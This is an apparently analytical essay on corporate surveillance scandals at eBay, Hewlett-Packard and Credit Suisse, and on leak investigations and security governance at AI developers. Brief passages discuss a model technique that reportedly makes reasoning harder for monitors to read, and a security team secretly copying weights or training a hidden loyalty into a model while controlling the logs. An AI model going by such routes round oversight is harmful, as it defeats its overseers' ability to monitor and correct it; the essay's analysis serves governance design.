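Ina and David Steiner, a married couple in Natick, Massachusetts, have published EcommerceBytes, a newsletter about online selling, since 1999. By 2019 it was irritating eBay's chief executive, Devin Wenig, its head of communications, Steve Wymer, and its head of global operations, Wendy Jones. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* of January 2024, in which eBay admitted the facts in return for a chance to have the charges dropped. Jones supervised Jim Baugh, who ran safety and security and had once worked for the CIA, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Baugh's staff included intelligence analysts and two retired police captains, who also helped protect executives.

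In March 2019 Wymer wrote, "I want to blow her site up." In April, after an article about Wenig's pay, he told Wenig, "we are going to crush this lady". On 31 May Jones, who was Baugh's manager, told Wymer that Baugh had come to her with "some thoughts" and that she had told him to "stand down and leave it alone". Wymer answered that she was being too kind and should tell Baugh to "be my advisor on this issue". Although Baugh didn't report to Wymer, Jones replied that Wymer could let Baugh know if he wanted him to proceed.

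A week later, one of the retired captains flew to Boston on Baugh's orders to watch the Steiners. He scrawled on their fence the name of an anonymous Twitter user who often criticized eBay. That month, a public relations consultant suggested pushing friendlier articles up the search results or closing the couple's eBay accounts, but the company did neither.

On 1 August Ina Steiner published an article about eBay's lawsuit against Amazon. Wenig texted Wymer 33 minutes later, "If we are ever going to take her down..now is the time." Wymer replied "On it" and passed the message to Baugh, adding, "I want her DONE". Wymer promised to "embrace managing any bad fall out". On 7 August Baugh asked whether it would be enough to "neutralize" the website within two weeks. "I want to see ashes," Wymer wrote. "As long as it takes. Whatever it takes." On 11 August Baugh told a subordinate he had been "ordered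 to find and destroy".

Baugh's team sent the Steiners live insects, a funeral wreath, a bloody pig mask and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. They threatened Ina Steiner from fake Twitter accounts, published the couple's address and advertised sexual encounters there. Then several of them flew to Massachusetts, followed David Steiner's car and tried to put a tracking device on it. The team planned for one of the captains to offer the Steiners eBay's help against the harassment, hoping to earn their goodwill.

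The team used prepaid phones and debit cards, and billed expenses to an outside contractor. Baugh had an analyst put the Steiners at the top of eBay's list of people who might endanger the company. He told her to write that they had made direct threats, and added "(make it up)". He told colleagues this would give the team something to show the police if anyone stopped them.

The Steiners noticed the surveillance and called the police, who traced rental cars to the team and asked eBay for help. eBay's general counsel opened an internal investigation. Baugh lied to the investigators and asked Wymer for "some top cover". The two spoke by phone for about ten minutes. When investigators later copied Wymer's phones, his August messages with Baugh about the Steiners were missing.

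All seven members of the team pleaded guilty. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Final Defendant in eBay Cyberstalking Case Sentenced* lists prison terms of 57 months for Baugh, 24 for David Harville, 18 for Philip Cooke and 12 for Stephanie Popp. Two analysts each got a year of home confinement. Brian Gilbert, the captain who had written on the fence, was sentenced last, in July 2024, to time served and a $20,000 fine. eBay paid $3 million, the most the law allowed for the six charges, and accepted an outside compliance monitor for three years.

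Prosecutors did not charge any of the three executives. Wenig's spokesman said he had "absolutely zero knowledge" of what the staff did, and his lawyers said he had meant only lawful action, according to ASIS International, a security industry body. eBay fired Wymer. It let Wenig resign in September 2019, publicly praised him and paid him more than $40 million in severance.

The Steiners sued the executives as well as the company. In August 2025 Judge Patti Saris let most of the case go to trial and wrote that Wenig's language "may reasonably be read as encouragement or inducement" (Manganis, 2025, *EBay, Former Execs Must Face Bulk Of Harassment Case*). She also cited Baugh's testimony that he would not have pursued the couple without executive "input". Baugh had a reason to say so, because the Steiners had agreed to release him from their damages claim in exchange for his evidence (Morton,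 *eBay, Ex-Execs Face Trial In Cyberstalking Scandal*).

The parties settled in July 2026, so no jury decided what the executives had intended. Willingham (2026) gives the terms in *eBay will pay nearly $50 million*. The couple received $48.7 million, of which eBay paid $46.15 million, Wenig $2 million, Jones $500,000 and Wymer $50,000. Another $7 million went to charities, including $1 million from Wenig, whose total of $3 million was less than 8 per cent of his severance. Wymer paid the least although his messages were the most violent, which suggests that the sums reflect bargaining more than blame. The settlement has no secrecy clause. In a statement that Steiner (2026) reprints in *EcommerceBytes Publishers Settle Lawsuit with eBay*, eBay condemned the staff who had pleaded guilty but acknowledged only an "unprofessional tone" in the executives' messages.

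### Hewlett-Packard's hunt for a leaker

Patricia Dunn, who chaired Hewlett-Packard's board, ordered an investigation to find out who was passing the board's confidential discussions to journalists. Congressman Ed Whitfield, who led the hearing published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006), saw nothing wrong with that aim but objected to the methods. By his account, Dunn and the general counsel, Ann Baskins, led the investigation for over a year, while Kevin Hunsaker, the company's chief ethics lawyer, oversaw the daily work.

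Hewlett-Packard hired outside investigators, who obtained the phone records of directors, employees and journalists by "pretexting" (impersonating people to get their private information). The investigators also followed people, tried to plant tracing software in a reporter's email and considered putting spies in newsrooms. Congresswoman Diana DeGette said the investigators had tracked directors' wives to bingo parlours and reporters to their children's schools.

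The operation had considerable legal supervision. Larry Sonsini, the board's outside lawyer, reviewed it and wrote in June 2006 that the pretexting was "well done and within legal limits". Whitfield replied that he knew of no legitimate way to get someone else's phone records without consent or a subpoena. The investigators had the records before Sonsini's review, so even a firm objection from him would not have protected anyone.

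Tom Perkins, a director, resigned in protest at the investigation. He later learned from his phone company that someone had obtained his records by deception, and he pressed Hewlett-Packard to disclose it, which the company did in September 2006. Dunn had planned to step down in January but resigned immediately, and the chief executive, Mark Hurd, replaced her as chair, according to JURIST's *HP braces for ‘pretexting’ hearing after board chair resigns* (2006). Baskins resigned on the morning of the hearing. She, Hunsaker and Anthony Gentilucci, the head of global security, refused to testify, according to Lochhead's *Scandal at Hewlett Packard From Silicon Valley's Parent to Big Brother* (2006).

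In December 2006, HP paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil case. Most of the money went into a fund for privacy and piracy investigations, and HP agreed to five years of stronger internal oversight of its inquiries (CRN, *HP Settles California 'Pretexting' Charges, Pays $14.5 Million*). Five people still faced criminal charges at that point (Anderson, 2006, *HP to Pay $14.5 Million in Settlement With State Over Spying*). Dunn was one of them, but a California judge dismissed the case against her in March 2007.

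How much Hurd knew is disputed. *HP stock unscathed by scandal, but $14.5M settlement highlights legal woes* (News On 6, 2006) says he "apparently knew very little to nothing" about the tactics. But Whitfield said company records showed that Hurd had received the results of both main phases of the investigation and information about the operation against the reporter. Hurd remained chief executive and replaced Dunn as chair, so a head of security could no longer take a complaint about the chief executive to a separate chair.

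A reporting line to the board would have done little to prevent this. Dunn had ordered the operation, and the other directors could hardly have supervised it because they were suspects in it.

### Detectives at Credit Suisse

Iqbal Khan, who had run wealth management at Credit Suisse, left in 2019 to join its rival UBS. That September he noticed detectives following him in Zurich and confronted them. The stated purpose of the surveillance was to find out whether he was recruiting the bank's staff or clients. A law firm hired by the bank reported that the chief operating officer, Pierre-Olivier Bouée, had ordered it. The firm said it had found no evidence that the chief executive, Tidjane Thiam, knew. Bouée and the head of security resigned in October.

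The bank later acknowledged that it had also watched Peter Goerke, its former head of human resources, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss regulator escalates probe into Credit Suisse*. Thiam, who denied knowing about either operation, left in February 2020.

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had by then appointed its own auditor, who found much more than the bank had. FINMA's *Credit Suisse observation activities* (2021) describes seven surveillance operations that the bank planned between 2016 and 2019, most of which it carried out. The targets included two executive board members, as well as former employees and outsiders abroad. Several executives knew about a plan to watch an employee in Asia.

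The bank's policies neither banned nor regulated surveillance. In most cases managers decided on it informally, without giving intelligible reasons or recording the risks. Members of the executive board sometimes used outside messaging services, which broke the bank's rules and meant that nobody could later trace all the messages. The bank's security service was heavily involved, but intermediaries stood between it and some of the people who carried out the surveillance. Their invoices gave few details, and in one case somebody altered an invoice to hide what a surveillance operation had cost.

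FINMA also found that some of the bank's statements to the public and to the regulator had been incomplete or wrong. It reprimanded two people in writing and opened proceedings against three more, without naming any of them. It ordered the bank to document any future surveillance and to have both the chief executive and the board's chair approve it.

### How a wish becomes an operation

| | eBay | Hewlett-Packard | Credit Suisse |
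|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Publishers of a newsletter | Directors, staff and journalists | Departing and former staff, and others |
| Who wanted action | Chief executive and head of communications | Board's chair | Chief operating officer, in Khan's case |
| What they asked for | "Take her down" | The name of the leaker | Mostly unrecorded |
| Who did the work | Security staff | Outside investigators, under the ethics lawyer | Detectives, with the security service involved |
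| Who paid | Team billed expenses to a contractor | Company | Bank, in some cases through intermediaries |
| Legal review beforehand | None known | Company lawyers helped to run it | None documented |
| Who exposed it | Victims and local police | A director who had resigned | The man the detectives followed |
| Staff | Seven convicted, four of them imprisoned | Ethics lawyer and security head left | Security head resigned |
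| Leaders | None charged; three paid towards the settlement | Chair resigned; judge dismissed her case | Chief operating officer and chief executive left |
| Company | $3 million penalty and $46.15 million to the victims | $14.5 million settlement | New controls ordered by FINMA |

At eBay, the instructions became more aggressive as they passed down the company. Wenig wrote "take her down", which could describe a tough press campaign. Wymer then wrote "I want her DONE", and Baugh turned that into an order to "find and destroy". The staff committed crimes without any executive having to describe one. This suited both groups, because the executives could deny approving the methods and the staff could still believe they had approval.

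The messages can support two accounts. In one, the executives wanted something ugly done and avoided saying so explicitly. In June Wymer had written happily of "a secret, we can't speak it out loud plan", though he may have meant the consultant's work. In the other, Baugh treated ordinary executive anger as permission for what he already wanted to do. In April or May, months before Wenig's text, he had told his analysts that they would write Ina Steiner an anonymous threatening letter, which they never sent. Jones's role is also ambiguous. She told Baugh to stand down, but Manganis reports that she had also told him early on to deal with the matter "off the radar".

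A company can act on this case without knowing which account is right, because under either one the campaign depended on a security unit treating an angry text message as an instruction. If the unit had required a plain written request, an executive would have had to state their intentions in writing, whether lawful or not.

Contractors make the instruction harder to trace. Judge Saris released from the case the security firm that had placed one of the analysts at eBay, because it could not reasonably have known what she was doing there. The ruling was fair to the firm, but it means the firm's involvement gave the Steiners no protection. Hewlett-Packard argued that it hadn't known how its consultants got the phone records, but Whitfield gave this "little credence" because the company had a duty to find out.

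Hewlett-Packard fits this pattern less well than the others. Dunn's request was specific, lawyers supervised the work, and the company had enough records to give Congress tens of thousands of documents. A clear purpose and documented legal advice therefore don't prevent abuse. Hewlett-Packard, eBay and Credit Suisse all lacked someone who could forbid a method and did not depend on the people who wanted the result.

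### The operations nobody discovered

The cases at all three companies are poor evidence of how common such conduct is, since they became known only because something went wrong. The same is true of older examples such as Ford's Service Department, whose men beat union organisers in front of photographers in 1937, and Renault, which wrongly accused three managers of spying in 2011. Three known cases imply about six in total if outsiders discover half of all such operations, or about 60 if they discover one in twenty, and the cases don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

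Credit Suisse had acknowledged two operations by September 2020, but FINMA's inquiry found that the bank had planned seven. Even the first came to light only because Khan noticed he was being followed. One bank can't show how many operations generally stay hidden, but it does show that a company's own count can be far too low, perhaps without the people who produce it knowing.

The known cases are probably also clumsier than the unknown ones. People notice a hired car that keeps driving past their house, but not an investigator searching their old messages on a company's servers. An AI developer could use such a search to target an internal critic without giving her any sign of it. The search would also be easier and cheaper than physical surveillance, and often within the investigator's ordinary powers.

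Four of eBay's staff went to prison, but prosecutors charged no executive. The executives may have committed no crime, or prosecutors may have doubted they could prove what "take her down" meant. A security employee asked to do something similar can't tell which explanation is right, but she can see that the staff were the ones imprisoned.

### Rules for surveillance of people

The simplest safeguard is to require a written request before the security department watches or investigates any named person. The request should state the rule or law the person may have broken, the evidence, the methods, the cost, an end date and who made the request. Nobody at eBay could have filled one in honestly for Ina Steiner, because she had broken no rule by writing articles. A dishonest official could invent threats, as Baugh did, so someone outside the security department also has to check the evidence.

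A company should also forbid its security staff to target people for what they say or publish, though it could still investigate critics for other reasons. If a former researcher publishes criticism of an AI developer and the access logs show that she copied model weights before leaving, the developer can investigate the copying in its own systems and call the police. It should not follow her, obtain her phone records or look into her family. The same rule would let investigators looking for a leaker check which employees opened a document, but not which sources a reporter had called.

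These limits would have to leave room for real threats. After someone attacks a chief executive's home, guards need to find out quickly who else has been making threats, and they can't wait for a committee's next meeting. Security staff could start protective work at once, provided that they stop if they don't get approval within, say, three days.

The person who approves surveillance must not be the requester, a target, or anyone the requester can dismiss. FINMA's rule for Credit Suisse partly meets this standard. It would have stopped Bouée from acting alone, and it creates a record of who agreed. But it relies on the chief executive and the chair, who are among the people most likely to want a critic watched, and it provides no second opinion when one person holds both posts. An independent director would usually be a better choice. Where directors are suspects, as at Hewlett-Packard,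 an outside monitor or a lawyer who does no other work for the company should decide.

The same rules have to cover contractors. eBay's agreement with prosecutors requires the company to describe services specifically in its contracts and to make sure contractors perform them. A security department could go further by hiring investigators directly and refusing any invoice that doesn't cite an approved request. An auditor could then match payments against requests once a year and spot vague or altered invoices.

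Targets have discovered these investigations largely by luck, so a company could also tell people afterwards that it investigated them, unless doing so would endanger someone or spoil a police inquiry. Under American law, courts must normally notify the people named in a wiretap order within 90 days of the order's end. Investigators who know their targets will read about their methods have a reason to choose ones they can defend.

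These rules would also help the people who receive the orders, because it is much easier for an analyst to ask her boss for the approval number than to tell him that he is asking for something criminal. Baugh's team included two former police captains and several junior analysts, and none of them went to eBay's lawyers or the police.

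## Leak investigations at AI developers

When a secret appears in the press, an AI developer has a legitimate reason to search its employees' messages. The search will probably find staff who talk to outsiders, and some of those employees will be critics of the company. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after such an investigation. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs.

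### From Hugging Face to the dismissals

After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, a coalition of AI policy and research leaders wanted the US government to open an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). OpenAI brought in the evaluation group METR, which published a detailed report in late August (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

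Outside investigators need people inside the company to explain its systems. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI. Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

A second dispute began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, published an article about a technique behind Astra, OpenAI's new model. The technique reportedly improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to humans. Safety researchers read that reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, so the technique makes the model harder to supervise. On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had deployed a model that it acknowledged would be harder to monitor. The technique was both a trade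 secret and a matter of public safety.

OpenAI treated the press report as a possible leak. According to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026), which relays reporting by The Wall Street Journal, the security team called the three researchers into meetings in September and asked them to unlock their personal phones, then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found their chats with him were set to delete messages automatically.

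The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. The first version of its article named nobody, but the newspaper later identified the three researchers using anonymous sources, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI had found the recorder in its executive conference room only the day before, so the discovery is unlikely to have prompted the inquiry.

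In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees published on 8 October, the researchers warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied the next day that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked the company to promise not to dismiss staff for sharing safety information. Constantin reports that they also sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups.

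### Two accounts of the same conduct

| Subject | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | What neither has published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissals | A "pattern of misconduct" in handling research information | They acted within their jobs and the norms of the time | The policies and the specific violations |
| Korbak's contact with METR | Does not link the dismissals to it | OpenAI told him it was the reason | What he sent METR |
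| Balesni's contact with outsiders | Included in the general charge | He removed sensitive details and checked with his managers | The material he shared |
| An executive's email | No public details | Wang opened one by mistake and reported it within minutes | The access records |
| The Astra article | Reportedly began the inquiry | They were not the source | Who the source was |

OpenAI told reporters that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that the company did not directly say which policies the three fired researchers had broken. Korbak says the company gave him its reason orally, not in writing. A dismissal letter would have shown whether a manager mentioned only one of several reasons or the company changed its explanation.

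Wang's account should be the easiest to check. She says OpenAI gave her access to the executive's email for recruiting and that the IT department did not remove it when she asked. In their letter, Korbak and colleagues add that her inbox did not show which email account a message belonged to. The company's records should show her IT request, when she opened the email and when she told the executive. If they match what she says, dismissing her only for opening the email would be very harsh.

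The Signal chats are much harder to judge because the messages may no longer exist. Someone leaking a design would have a reason to delete them, but some people delete all their private messages out of habit. An empty chat is not enough for OpenAI to prove that a secret was shared in it, or for the researchers to clear themselves. A rule against using disappearing messages for company business would solve part of this problem if it were in place beforehand and applied to executives too.

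### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI and elsewhere

OpenAI had dismissed another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. According to Free Press Journal, he said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that June, he said he had removed sensitive details from the document. He also said the company's example of confidential content was a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028.

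Aschenbrenner also said that OpenAI had earlier given him a formal warning after he sent directors a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies. By his account, OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with his description of its security.

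Both cases involved safety researchers who had contact with outside experts and said they had removed the sensitive parts. This similarity might reflect hostility to safety staff. But safety staff also talk to outside experts more than most engineers do, so even a fair investigator would find more of them close to the limits of what staff may disclose.

Other developers have also punished leaks. In February 2021 Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the Ethical AI team in its research division, which was separate from DeepMind. Google said she had moved confidential documents and colleagues' private data out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence that Google had mistreated her colleague Timnit Gebru, whose departure she had criticised. In February 2025 Meta told The Verge that it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information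 and expected to dismiss more. The number of dismissals makes a purge of individual critics less likely, but outsiders cannot tell without more details whether Meta treated them all alike.

At xAI, Benjamin De Kraker resigned in February 2025 after posting a personal ranking of AI models that included the unreleased Grok 3. He said the company had told him to delete the post or lose his job. Elon Musk, xAI's chief executive, had already talked about Grok 3 in public, but engineers don't normally have a chief executive's authority to announce products. Less is known about how Anthropic handles suspected leakers, though it has recruited intelligence specialists to monitor staff.

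### Searching messages with AI

In February 2026 The Information reported, citing a single source, that OpenAI's security team used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. Staff gave it the text of a news article, and it searched internal documents, Slack messages and email for the published information, then suggested who could have seen that material. It isn't known whether OpenAI used this tool to investigate the three researchers.

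An automated search of employees' messages can cover years of correspondence in minutes, but most of the people it flags may be innocent. Suppose one of 5,000 employees leaked a document. If the tool always flags the leaker and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag about 51 people, 50 of them innocent. An investigator who treats a flag as grounds for inspecting a personal phone would then inspect the phones of about 50 innocent people. An investigator with time to inspect only a few may start with people management already distrusts.

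A tool that searches messages for the source of a leak can't flag anyone whose messages it doesn't cover. If the company excludes executives' email, every leak will seem to come from lower-ranking staff, including leaks that executives arranged. The security team should record which accounts the tool covers and every search made with it. Those records would also show whether investigators started with a leaked document or with a critic's name.

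### When a safety disclosure breaks confidentiality

Suppose a researcher tells an outside expert that a new model hides more of its reasoning. This warns someone who can assess the danger, but it may also indirectly tell a competitor which design works. Her motive and the rule she broke therefore can't settle whether she did the right thing. How much detail the expert needed is a better guide. An expert can usually assess the loss of visibility into the model's reasoning without knowing how to build the model, but sometimes the danger comes from the design itself, and the expert needs to know how it works.

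A 2024 open letter from current and former employees of frontier AI developers, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked companies not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. The letter accepted that staff should avoid releasing such information unnecessarily. Under this proposed compromise, a company must offer a working internal process before it can fault someone for disclosing the information publicly.

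The three researchers deny having disclosed any confidential information. If that is true, their case is not about whether a safety motive excuses a leak, and OpenAI either got the facts wrong or defined sensitive information much more broadly than the researchers did.

OpenAI can't easily publish the evidence that would settle the matter. Proving that someone revealed a secret might require revealing it again, and the company also owes former employees some privacy. These are good reasons for discretion, but it leaves outsiders to rely on the word of a company that was the alleged victim and also investigated and decided the case.

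### Telling enforcement from retaliation

A company enforcing a rule should be able to show that the rule existed in writing and that the accused knew it. OpenAI says its policies were clear. Korbak and colleagues reply that the company was developing policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". Both statements could be true, because a general ban on sharing sensitive information may be clear even if it is unclear how the ban applies to a conversation with an invited auditor. Outsiders cannot tell how much the three had to guess about what was allowed until OpenAI publishes the wording of the policies, which it could do without exposing any research.

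It also matters whether others who did the same thing kept their jobs. Balesni says directors and top executives knew he was working on cross-company commitments. If any of them discussed the same subject with outsiders, investigators should have asked what they shared and whether they used disappearing messages. No one has said publicly whether the security team asked to see an executive's phone.

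All three researchers had posted on X in September, calling on developers to control the pace of AI or raising safety concerns, which makes the choice of targets look suspicious. But 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition on pacing AI development, so that opinion was hardly unusual at the company.

If a leak inquiry singles out three employees and all three are prominent critics, how suspicious that looks depends on the comparison group. Suppose 200 employees had broken the same rule and ten of them were prominent critics. If the company picked three of the 200 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is about one in 11,000. But a leak inquiry starts with the people who knew the secret. If only 20 of the rule-breakers knew it, including all ten critics, the chance rises to about one in ten. These figures are invented, but OpenAI could calculate the real ones from its records.

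The origin of the inquiry favours OpenAI somewhat, because a press report about a confidential design is an ordinary reason to look for a leak, whoever the company's critics were. But nobody has said publicly who ordered the phone checks or chose the three. In its statements, OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information, not of being the article's source. The leak inquiry therefore seems to have ended in dismissals for other offences. This can happen honestly, since a phone search may reveal something unrelated, but a company could also use such a search to find a pretext for dismissal.

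An independent reviewer could settle most of these questions in private. By 11 October Bot Mutiny had found no report of an outside review of either side's account. The researchers addressed their letter to bodies including the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it is unclear whether the committee can review a dismissal. A lawyer with no other work for OpenAI could examine the phone evidence, the policies and comparable cases, then publish a finding on each allegation without revealing secrets. METR knows the company but would be a poor choice, because Korbak's dealings with it are part of the dispute.

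On the public evidence, the weakest part of OpenAI's case is the limited chance the accused had to respond. The September meetings gave them some opportunity, at least about their phones and chats. But their letter mentions a rumoured allegation about a shared board-level memo, which they say the company never raised with them. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him that the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI says its investigation was thorough.

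A company that fears a leak has to cut off a suspect's access quickly. It can do that by suspending the person on full pay. It can then give them the allegations in writing and hear their answer before deciding whether to dismiss them.

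## Whether an independent security function becomes a power of its own

A head of security who can suspend a researcher during a leak inquiry could also suspend the chief executive if she were independent enough. Her independence is meant to make this possible, but the main objection to it is that she might use that power for her own ends.

Suppose a developer has adopted all the protections described so far. Only the board can dismiss its head of security, the access logs go straight to her, and she meets the directors without executives present. The chief executive decides that her department is slow and expensive and plans to cut it by a third. She searches his records, as she is entitled to, and finds that he once opened a restricted file without approval. She suspends his access and tells the directors that she suspects something worse, but can't explain why without exposing her methods.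 The directors aren't engineers, and everyone who could check her claim works for her, so they may well send him on leave. She may believe what she tells them, because someone whose job is to look for betrayal will easily suspect the motives of a leader who wants to weaken security.

It is also hard to judge how well a head of security is doing. A chief executive who runs the company badly loses customers and money, but if nothing leaks for a year, the security team may have stopped the spies or there may have been none. A team that can lock everyone else out of the training systems could also copy the weights or train a secret loyalty into a model, while controlling the logs that should show it had done so.

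The head of security gets her power from the ordinary tools of her job. Her investigators build up files on people, including their debts, affairs and angry messages about directors. Anyone who knows that such a file may exist has reason to fear her, even if she never makes a threat. She controls access, so she can stop a person's work in seconds, and she controls the logs, so she can shape the record of what that person did. Her methods are kept secret so that spies can't evade them, which also prevents colleagues from noticing when a method is worthless. Her accusations do damage before anyone has tested them, because a company can't let a suspected spy keep working. Without these powers, though, she couldn't catch real spies.

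### The guardianship dilemma

Political scientists who study armies call this the guardianship dilemma. An army strong enough to protect a state is also strong enough to seize it, so keeping the army too weak for a coup may leave the state unprotected. Scholars usually infer that dangerous enemies make coups more likely, because such enemies force rulers to build strong armies. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that this overlooks the fact that generals who seize power must then face the same enemies.

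In their model, a ruler chooses a general and gives him resources. His strength is his competence multiplied by those resources, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1. In any fight, each side's chance of winning is its share of the combined strength. The general either stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is then in charge has to fight an outside threat. Ending up as ruler is worth 1 to the general, keeping his old position is worth *b*, and defeat is worth nothing. A coup also costs him *c* whether or not it succeeds. With strength *s* and an outside threat of size *T*, he stays loyal if

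b × s/(s + T) ≥ s/(s + 1) × s/(s + T) − c.

The left side is his payoff from staying loyal: the value of his position multiplied by his chance of surviving the outside threat. The right side is his payoff from a coup, which requires him to defeat the ruler's guards and then the outsiders, minus the cost of the coup. A larger threat reduces the rewards of both choices but not the cost of the coup, so a large enough threat always makes loyalty the better choice.

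The table uses the values in McMahon and Slantchev's own charts, 0.25 for *b* and 0.30 for *c*, with two illustrative levels of strength.

| General's strength | Outside threat | Chance of beating the threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 | Loyalty |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 0.08 | −0.08 | Loyalty |
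| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.14 | Loyalty |

A ruler who knows the size of the threat can always prevent a coup by giving the general a strength of 4 against a large threat and only 2 against a small one. If only the general knows the size, the ruler may misjudge it. When the ruler prepares for a large threat but it is small, the general has the strength for a coup and little to fear afterwards. When the ruler wrongly expects a small threat, the general stays loyal but has only a one-in-three chance of defeating the real one. McMahon and Slantchev therefore attribute disloyalty to uncertainty about the threat rather than to the threat itself.

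They also conclude that a ruler should hire the most competent general available and control him by limiting his resources, since an incompetent general would waste whatever resources he got. They cite Saddam Hussein, who kept or promoted 19 of his 27 most senior commanders after the Iran-Iraq war, though they call this evidence only suggestive.

Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, is less hopeful that strong outside threats keep an army loyal. Generals can also betray a ruler by standing aside while outsiders overthrow him, and a competent army often survives the change of regime. In Paine's account, only outsiders who threaten the whole elite make such an army loyal.

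### From armies to companies

The point about uncertainty applies well to AI companies. A company relies largely on its head of security to estimate how many spies are targeting it, and sets her budget and powers accordingly. If she overstates the threat, deliberately or by mistake, she gets more power than it justifies. A second estimate from a government agency or other developers would make this less likely. The advice on hiring also applies, because a capable head of security with limited powers is better than a weak one with wide powers.

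The reassuring part of the model mostly doesn't carry over to AI labs, so more foreign spies are no reason to expect a more loyal security department. A general who seizes a state has to defend it, but a head of security who drives out a chief executive leaves someone else to run the company and can find another job if a rival then steals the weights. Paine's argument fits her case better, because competent security staff are useful to whoever takes over.

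The model also leaves out the directors, shareholders and courts that have authority over both a company's leader and its head of security. A head of security has no troops either, though troops may matter less than they used to. Brooks argues in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy* that recent technology has created means of coercion outside the armed forces. Control over a frontier AI model could become one of them.

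### Harry Bennett at Ford

Henry Ford hired Harry Bennett in 1915 and soon sent him to the company's River Rouge plant to be his "eyes and ears". According to American Heritage's *Power Is The Prize*, Ford told Bennett, "I'm the only one who can fire you." Bennett had no official title, but his Service Department grew to about 3,000 people, according to The Henry Ford's *Harry Bennett (1892-1979)*. Much of its work was legitimate, such as preventing fires and theft and protecting Ford's grandchildren from kidnappers, but its men also spied on workers, on one another and increasingly on executives. When an executive wondered whether Ford knew all the facts, Ford answered, "I don't want to know the facts." Bennett kept no records, so only he understood the whole network.

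After Ford's first stroke, in 1938, Bennett could increasingly decide for himself what Ford wanted. Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, recalled that when an important matter came up, Bennett would drive away for a few hours and return with Ford's decision. Henry Ford II checked and found that Bennett hadn't seen Ford on those occasions. In April 1943 the head of purchasing lost his job after refusing to give an order to a supplier Bennett favoured.

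Ford's only son, Edsel, the company's president, died the next month. A lawyer then drafted an addition to Ford's will that would put the company under a board of trustees for ten years after Ford's death. Bennett later wrote that he was to be the board's secretary. The family knew nothing about it, and the lawyer had heard Ford's wishes only from Bennett. When Henry Ford II found out, Bennett burned the document in front of one of Henry's allies. The lawyer came to believe Ford had never signed it.

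Ford's wife and Edsel's widow, Eleanor, each controlled large blocks of voting shares. Eleanor threatened to sell hers unless Ford handed the presidency to his grandson, and Ford gave way. The board met on 21 September 1945, and the new president removed Bennett from power the same day. Some of these details come from the memoirs of rivals who contradict each other, but the Detroit Historical Society's *Bennett, Harry* also reports that Ford had wanted Bennett to succeed him.

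Bennett was hardly an independent head of security. He answered only to Henry Ford, and once Ford's mind failed, he answered to nobody. By Bennett's account, board meetings were farcical when Ford attended and meant nothing when he didn't. Directors who took their job seriously could probably have stopped Bennett years earlier.

### J. Edgar Hoover's FBI

J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI from 1924 until he died in 1972, formally under the attorney general. Nicholas Katzenbach, an attorney general in the 1960s, told the Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, that Hoover had succeeded in "having it both ways". The attorney general took public responsibility for the FBI's work, while Hoover's reputation protected him from the attorney general.

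His files also protected him. The Church Committee's *Political Abuse of Intelligence Information* (1976) describes how the FBI gave presidents information on their critics, sometimes without being asked. When seven senators criticised the bombing of North Vietnam in 1967, President Johnson's staff asked the FBI for material on each of them and got it. Politicians believed, correctly, that the FBI held damaging information about them. Hale Boggs, the House majority leader, spoke of a "fear" of the bureau.

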